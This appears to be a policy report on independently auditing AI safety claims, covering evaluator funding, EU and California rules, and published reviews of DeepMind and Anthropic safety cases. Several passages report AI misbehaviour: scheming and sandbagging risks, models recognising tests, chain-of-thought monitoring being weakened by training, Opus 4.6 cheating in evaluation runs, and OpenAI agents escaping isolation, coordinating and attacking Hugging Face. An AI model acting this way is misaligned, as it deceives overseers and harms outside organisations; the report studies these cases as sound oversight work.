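One remedy discussed for rating agencies was to assign them at random, so that banks could not choose their own. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI verification. That seems too strong, because a public body could assign verifiers at random but give more work to those that do it well. Verifiers would then compete to impress the public body instead of the developer, provided the body could recognise good work.

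### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) already inspects financial auditors' work without waiting for a company to collapse. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select particular audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

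Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. In the invented case, an inspector could read the file on the 300 attempts and ask why the reviewer had accepted results from version B as evidence about the version on sale. Even without knowing whether the model was dangerous, she could see that nobody had tested that assumption.

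An inspector can also be compromised. In 2018, American prosecutors charged former PCAOB staff and KPMG partners over leaks of which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the staff had gone to work for KPMG, and another was hoping to. An AI inspectorate would have to recruit from a much smaller pool of experts, so it would need cooling-off rules at least as much as the auditors do.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a different arrangement, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the government supervises. The body would test models itself, so someone else would still have to check the quality of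 its tests.

### Who should pay?

| Source of money | Who would probably choose the evaluator | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Work can start at once | The evaluator may soften its findings to keep the contract |
| Donors | The evaluator and developer, by agreement | No fees from the developer | Money is unpredictable, and donors may have stakes in AI companies |
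| A voluntary industry pool | The fund | No direct payment from developer to evaluator | Members can leave or influence the fund |
| A compulsory levy | A public body | A developer can't stop paying after a bad report | It needs legislation |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer loses money if it misses a danger | Its losses stop at the policy limit |
| The state | A government agency | No commercial tie to the developer | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

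Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Even the lower contribution would cover several AAL-2 audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million or more each. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to set up the fund. Because the forum represents developers, its members would need to give up control early.

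A levy works like a funding pool that nobody can leave. It has a precedent in the PCAOB, which gets most of its budget from compulsory fees on listed companies, although those companies still pay their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes making one body responsible for both accreditation and funding. That would make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly evaluator, but an evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse might have no other source of accreditation or funding.

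Insurers have the most direct reason to want accurate findings. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, German entrepreneurs founded the first of the TÜV inspection bodies to inspect and insure boilers. A single boiler explosion does limited damage, but an AI catastrophe could cost far more than a policy covers. If a policy paid at most $1 billion for a catastrophe that cost $100 billion, the insurer would bear 1% of the loss and would want only as much inspection as that share justified. Insurers would also have little liability to cover unless the law held developers responsible for the harm.

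State funding avoids these commercial incentives, but a government that wants its AI industry to beat its rivals may not welcome bad news about it. A mixture of sources is probably safer than any single one, with a levy funding routine work and some donor or state money for evaluators who want to examine what that work leaves out. Those evaluators would still need access, which developers can currently refuse.

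## What do laws and official codes now require?

Developers can usually refuse outside evaluation because few laws require it. As of December 2026, the main laws and codes on AI risk require a good deal of documentation and record-keeping but much less independent checking. They contain almost nothing on how much evidence is enough.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

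The high-risk rules resemble an auditor's documentation standard. Before a company puts a system on the market, it must prepare a technical file that explains the main design choices and the reasons for them. The file must include test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. The company must keep this file for ten years. The system must also log events automatically while it runs, but the minimum period for keeping those logs is six months. A job applicant who challenged a decision after a year might therefore find a full account of the design but no record of how the system handled her application.

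Companies must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", a modest form of pre-registration. However, they choose the thresholds themselves, and the Act requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable. They also assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses. Outside bodies do this mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices.

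These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model. If the model poses "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

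Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating. On paper, this right of access is stronger than that of any embedded evaluator at OpenAI, because the developer can't negotiate it away. But the Commission decides when to use it, and no model has to pass such an evaluation before release.

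### The code that fills in the Act

The EU AI Act states its duties for the riskiest models only briefly. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets them out in detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

A signatory must normally give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how the company decided to go ahead, and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer in the invented case would have to list further training among those conditions. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five transcripts out of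 300 would probably miss a rare success, but they could easily show that most attempts ended in refusals.

Signatories to the code keep their documentation for at least ten years after release. They should make their evaluations valid and reproducible, and try to minimise sandbagging. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. AEF-1 uses the same figure, which is several times as long as SecureBio had with Astra.

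Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It also does not need them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

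Under the first exception, any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. The second could apply often while the field of outside evaluators is so small, but it at least leaves a record, because the developer must explain in the Model Report why it used no outside evaluator.

The code covers proof in more detail than any of the laws. Signatories define measurable levels of risk in advance and add a safety margin for the limits of their tests. But each developer sets its own levels and margin, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions from the same test result of 0 in 300 and both comply with the code.

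### What California asks of developers

SB 53, California's main law on catastrophic AI risk, took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report on each new model before deploying it. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

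A large developer must also follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes once-voluntary promises enforceable, which gives developers more reason to keep them vague.

SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, but not the full reasoning behind them. If a developer redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. The law has no similar requirement to keep test logs. A developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it can comply by reporting that none did.

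The closest thing to a standard of proof is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The claim of "fewer than 1%" in the invented case might well be exempt, even though the developer had tested a slightly different model, because reasonable people often assume that results for one model hold for a similar one.

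California has twice come close to requiring outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required them for the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030. An analysis by the California Assembly lists their removal among several changes that met opponents' concerns.

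The rules for reporting incidents are the other weak point. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters describes the threshold for reporting as high because the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that actually happen. The National Law Review also lists as reportable cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. But if a model broke out of a test and entered another company's computers, the incident might not qualify if nobody was hurt.

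### Who may carry out an audit

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI developers. According to Mondaq, California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires any developer to get an audit.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The reviewer who checked for minutes of the post-release meetings was probably conducting such an audit, at least if the meetings were part of a framework that SB 53 requires. Repeating the 300 attempts as a test of whether the model was dangerous probably would not qualify. The law therefore seems to regulate compliance review more than model testing.

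An earlier draft of the companion law defined a covered audit as a check on whether the system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version replaced these requirements with internal controls. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces both versions.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state. To register, auditors must name the standards they use and describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. This is a little like a written *Daubert* hearing, except that auditors can redact trade secrets, and those who make no such claims do not have to justify their methods.

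Her report must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the company followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope;
- the limitations, including anything in scope that she did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that she followed the law.

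Under AB 1405, an auditor must keep the report and its supporting documentation for at least ten years, three years longer than the PCAOB requires of financial auditors. The report's line on limitations is particularly useful because it would record a company's refusal to give the auditor transcripts. The auditor delivers the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it.

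The independence rules cover most of the pressures that financial auditors face. An auditor can't take a job with conflicting interests, review her own work, or negotiate for employment with the client during the audit. The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic would have broken this last rule if the assessment had been an audit covered by the new law. Someone who had real responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the client must wait 12 months before auditing it. The final text lets an auditor join the client the day after she finishes the audit, though an earlier draft required her to wait 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their own profession's standards.

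SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called "independent verification organizations", that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each must send the state an annual report on its methods and on changes in its funding. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on 1 January. The state still has to write the criteria for recognition, so no organisation can have this status yet.

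### What an audit does for a developer in court

Under an early draft of SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over an injury caused by a certified model would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final text, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit.

Mondaq says this phrase is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. But the wording isn't limited to evidence that helps the developer, so a victim could presumably cite an audit whose warnings the developer had ignored. A judge or jury can also consider the audit's quality, which would have mattered less under the earlier presumption. This reduces the risk that developers will buy a certificate purely as legal protection.

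The draft would also have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for assessing AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and one for developers that go well beyond it, according to a separate California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers dropped the commission, leaving only AB 1405's instruction to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards are mostly unavailable for tests of dangerous capabilities, so a registered auditor could lawfully accept 0 in 300 as sufficient or insist on 3,000 attempts.

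### California's next step

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom sped up their implementation. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The ban on audits by unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

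The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on whether to embed verifiers at all large frontier developers, have them check the documents that developers file, and require a "kill switch" for shutting models down. The agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed licensed private verifiers three years earlier.

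The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu news agency report, adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. That would improve on OpenAI's pilot review, which let the company redact the public summary.

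CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals. The state could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lacked independence or skill, and would consider assigning verifiers to developers itself. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that use.

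The shutdown power includes something like a standard of proof. According to UA.News, officials could halt a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

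"Compelling evidence" isn't one of the usual court standards, and the burden of proof would fall on the state. A 9.3% chance that a model is dangerous would almost certainly not justify a shutdown, although it was more than enough to justify holding back the release in the invented case. A stricter standard may be sensible for an emergency power, since switching off a model that hospitals already use does more harm than delaying a new one. But a strict shutdown standard makes the release standard more important, and the published accounts of the recommendations don't include one.

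None of this is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the outgoing and incoming governors both support the plan, but lawmakers have already removed mandatory audits from one bill, so the governors' support may not be enough to pass it.

### Illinois, New York and the White House

Illinois has gone further than California on audits. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The audits begin in 2028. A yearly audit may find that a developer ignored its own rules, but often after a model's release. A duty to hire an auditor also doesn't settle how much evidence the auditor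 needs before giving the developer a clean report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. It doesn't require an annual outside audit.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all familiar features of financial auditing. The accord carries no legal penalty for companies that break it, so the effect of an unfavourable audit would depend on how the company's board,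 its customers or the president chose to respond.

### Certificates for management systems

Companies can now seek outside certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation must document these and give written reasons for leaving out any of the standard's listed controls.

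A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue the certificates. The British Standards Institution published it in Britain partly to prevent a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*. Hundreds of British firms already offered AI assurance, and many of the services came from companies that also develop AI.

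Under both standards, the organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the certifier checks whether it manages risk as the standard requires. Neither standard limits how dangerous a model may be. In the invented case, a certifier might confirm that the developer has a procedure for retesting models after further training. She wouldn't normally test whether the version on sale can do the dangerous tasks, and she might not notice that staff had skipped the procedure in April.

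Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. In 2026, its AI agents were among those that broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. A well-managed company can still build a system that behaves in ways it didn't expect, so the attacks aren't evidence that the certifier made a mistake. But a customer would have been wrong to read the certificate as a statement about Claude's behaviour.

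### The gaps side by side

The table leaves out Illinois and New York, whose laws mostly resemble SB 53, and the White House accord, which has no legal force.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Written reasons | Records | Independent review | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Future: December 2027 or August 2028 | Reasons for design choices; signed test reports | Technical file for 10 years; logs for at least 6 months | Mostly self-assessment | Thresholds that the company sets in advance; "acceptable" risk |
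| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Account of training, testing and results | Up-to-date technical documentation | The Commission may evaluate a model | State-of-the-art methods for the riskiest models; no pass mark |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary | Detailed case for release, and when it would fail | At least 10 years | Required, with two exceptions | Risk levels and safety margin that the developer sets |
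| SB 53 | In force | Framework and summaries of assessments | Originals of redacted documents for 5 years | Optional, but developers must disclose it | Good faith and reasonableness, for public statements only |
| AB 1405 | Future: registration compulsory from 2029 | Audit results, their basis and limitations | At least 10 years | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | None |
| SB 813 | Future and voluntary | Verifiers' annual reports on their methods | Originals of redacted reports for 5 years | Optional | None |
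| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Risk assessments; reasons for omitting controls | Period that the organisation sets | Certifier checks the management system | Risk criteria that the organisation sets |

The last column has the fewest entries, and the developer usually decides what those entries mean. A law could require better evidence without setting the same probability for every model. For example, it could require developers to publish their threshold before testing, report the upper bound as well as the score, and state what chance of sandbagging they assumed. The EU code already contains parts of this.

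Lawmakers have reason to be careful about requiring assessments. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess only to satisfy a law. An assessor may then find it harder to persuade staff to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run only for show. Both views are plausible, and which one holds probably depends on what the law requires. If it requires only that an audit be held, staff can comply with a meeting and a signature. Outsiders have something to check if the law requires a published threshold and result.

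### One standard or many

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, objects that California's rules could fragment auditing standards. A company that sells the same model in California, Illinois and Europe might have to pay for several audits that check mostly the same things but use different terms. The few qualified evaluators would then spend time reformatting evidence that they could have spent testing models.

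SB 813 directs the state, "to the extent practicable", to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept reports that a company prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq warns that acceptance isn't automatic, because someone must first check what the earlier audit left out. For example, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might reuse the evidence about its procedures but still need a separate check on whether it followed its safety framework.

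Bauer-Kahan thinks that once one place adopts rules, others can adopt them more easily. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, but O'Shaughnessy thinks an international system will be very hard to build until the United States has a national one. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would write testing requirements into federal law, but in September one of its supporters was still asking for a committee vote.

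## What has outside review of AI safety claims found so far?

The most detailed public reviews of AI safety claims so far have depended on developers choosing to share information. Google DeepMind published a safety case that anyone could critique, and Anthropic gave METR confidential material to check.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is some knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it. Gemini did badly on tests of both abilities, although lacking either one would be enough to support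 the claim.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) reports a review of this argument by six outsiders with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, working from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

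The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, drew up a model of the system in use, and worked out how an AI inside Google could cause severe harm. Finally, they weighed the test results and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it. This is a good way to find faults, but it also makes a long list of them unsurprising.

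Many of the faults the reviewers found were missing definitions. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released Gemini or had published it only as research. They judged it as support for a release decision, which is a harsh standard if DeepMind never meant it to be used that way.

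The first step of DeepMind's argument depends on comparing AI to employees. DeepMind claimed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm to a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. It labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

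The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples are weaker than the review suggests. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate harm, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. But DeepMind's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was not limited to scheming. CrowdStrike is a fair objection to a claim that broad, because one bad change got past ordinary checks and did billions of dollars of damage. DeepMind could have avoided the objection by limiting the claim to harm caused by scheming.

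### How strongly did the tests support the claim?

Two reviewers weighed the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They answered in words, on a five-category scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to combine neatly.

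| DeepMind's claim | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the skill that real scheming needs | Moderate | Parts of the test suite do require the model to conceal what it is doing |
| Gemini does worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate | It did poorly on the tasks that depend most on stealth |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak | The tasks are narrow, and tools or other software might add to its ability |
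| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak | The tasks cover only part of what DeepMind means by awareness |
| Gemini fails the awareness tasks | Moderate | It failed most of them, as the claim predicts |
| Gemini lacks basic situational awareness | Weak | It might gain awareness in use, from its instructions, memory or repeated sessions |

The tests therefore gave moderate support to claims about how Gemini behaved during testing, but only weak support to claims about what it could do at work inside Google, which are the claims a release decision would depend on.

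*Lessons from External Review* also found less evidence than the number of tests suggested. Only two of the five stealth tests were very informative. A model could fail one of the others through bad planning, even if it was stealthy, and another measured persuasion more than concealment. Nine of the 11 awareness tests were versions of the same puzzle, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct awareness tests.

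Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail any one test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would then favour the conclusion that a model lacks situational awareness by 2^11, or 2,048, to 1. If the 11 amounted to only three independent failures, the ratio would be 8 to 1, and treating them all as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of 256.

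DeepMind had acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging but, according to the reviewers, did nothing to rule it out. The reviewers also thought DeepMind should have tested the whole deployed system, which they divide into 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind tested only the language model at the system's centre.

Better tests would not have fully satisfied the reviewers. They argue that engineers of conventional systems that could cause severe harm usually have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that nobody can show this just by observing how a system behaves. If regulators applied that standard to AI, they would probably have to block every powerful model until developers had much better evidence beyond observed behavior. Whether that is too strict depends mostly on how much harm one thinks an internally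 deployed model could do, which is why the reviewers complained so much about the missing definition.

### Which methods were worth the effort?

Combining the doubts from the reviewers' first separate readings took the least effort of the methods and worked surprisingly well. It produced many of the points that the reviewers later developed in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering spotted more. The reviewers also lost track of a few early doubts. For example, one noticed at the start that DeepMind called its argument one about inability, although much of it concerned whether humans would catch the model, but nobody followed this up fully.

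The two people who weighed the evidence thought the exercise forced them to look at it from different angles, but they did not find the ratings directly useful. They recommend the exercise if there is time. They seem to undervalue the ratings a little, since one of the review's clearest results is that the evidence moderately supports the narrow claims and weakly supports the broad ones.

Modelling the system and the routes to harm took more time, partly because the reviewers were reconstructing analyses that DeepMind had not published. With closer contact, they could have returned the case early and asked for the missing material. They still think reviewers should do some of this modelling before seeing the developer's version, because it improves their understanding and makes them less likely to adopt the developer's blind spots.

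Their check of the argument's logic produced 20 defeaters, or reasons for doubt. DeepMind had already raised ten of them, but had said that its conclusion would hold in the near future anyway, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. In those ten cases, the outside reviewers contributed by insisting on an answer.

The review came out about 11 months after the safety case. DeepMind had expected the case to hold only for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The review reports no resulting change to the case. It took four months of one person's time, which is not much for a claim this important, but a reviewer who wants to influence a release has to start before the developer publishes.

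### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR had closer contact with Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on misaligned goals in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

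METR's small team read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing such things down, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes monitoring less reliable.

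Anthropic replied that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best example so far of an outside review correcting a safety claim. METR couldn't have found the mistake in the documents, because Anthropic itself had the wrong answer.

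The exchange lasted about two months. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. These counts are only a rough measure of progress, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic resolved some of the old ones with explanations instead of changes. METR agreed that the risk was low.

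METR could check little of what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

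### Agreeing with the answer but not the evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR saw the five passages that Anthropic planned to redact and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's main concern was evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better because of it.

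METR could also compare Anthropic's claims with its own experience of the model. While measuring time horizons, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in five. The comparison isn't rigorous, because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. But it still casts some doubt on Anthropic's claim that its efforts to give the model a good character had been largely effective.

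Anthropic privately told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's capabilities. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws. Readers of the public report had no reason to make either adjustment. After Anthropic revised its report in March, METR (2026) removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review.

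METR was much more critical of a section in another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, which was roughly that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

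METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on the survey questions and a summary of what happened next. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up with each of them. Four then said that the model fell short. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but noted that Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested higher risk.

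The wording was a bigger problem, because the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero, so even 16 honest and well-informed answers of "unlikely" could not establish that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

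METR (2026) accepted the report's conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer.

### Were the reviewers right?

Nobody can tell yet whether METR and Anthropic accurately assessed the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. No catastrophe has followed from either model, but catastrophes are so rare that this would be likely even if both organizations had badly underestimated the risk.

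METR also wrote in its sabotage review that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence about whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous, but Anthropic didn't have it on the day of release. A reviewer who had the same documents but had to decide before release might not have approved the model. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it decided to release the model.

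There is also no comparison group. Anthropic has an internal team that reviews its risk reports, and that team might have found some of the same errors without METR. Measuring what outside review adds would require comparing similar reports with and without it, or having two teams review the same report separately and checking how much their findings overlap. The cases so far are few and all involve developers that were willing to expose their reasoning, so they provide very little evidence about how a review would go at a reluctant company.

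Anthropic could also veto publication of both of METR's 2026 reviews. It let both go ahead, including the one in which METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The only redaction was a minor point, which METR rephrased to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had not been published. Still, a veto can make the published record look better than the full set of reviews. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

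### Investigating something that went wrong

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all published reports on the attack on 26 August. METR investigated what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

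METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them, not to steal the answers. Establishing the counts takes little more than complete logs, but METR had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote. The same worry about chains of thought applies here, since a model may not write down why it is doing something, so the wording should not be much stronger than "seemed".

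An investigation like this also has a big advantage over a safety review. METR knew which route the agents had taken, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's case had to imagine how an AI inside a company might cause harm and could be wrong about which route mattered. The drawback is that an investigation can begin only after the harm has happened.

### Most audits of whole systems are still proposals

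DeepMind's tests covered the model but not the system around it, which is common. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, of which 38 (65.5%) proposed or outlined a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

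Davis and colleagues compare this work with aerospace, where certification requires independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level. They find large gaps between those expectations and what the AI literature offers. They also warn that the growing number of publications doesn't show that the methods have matured.

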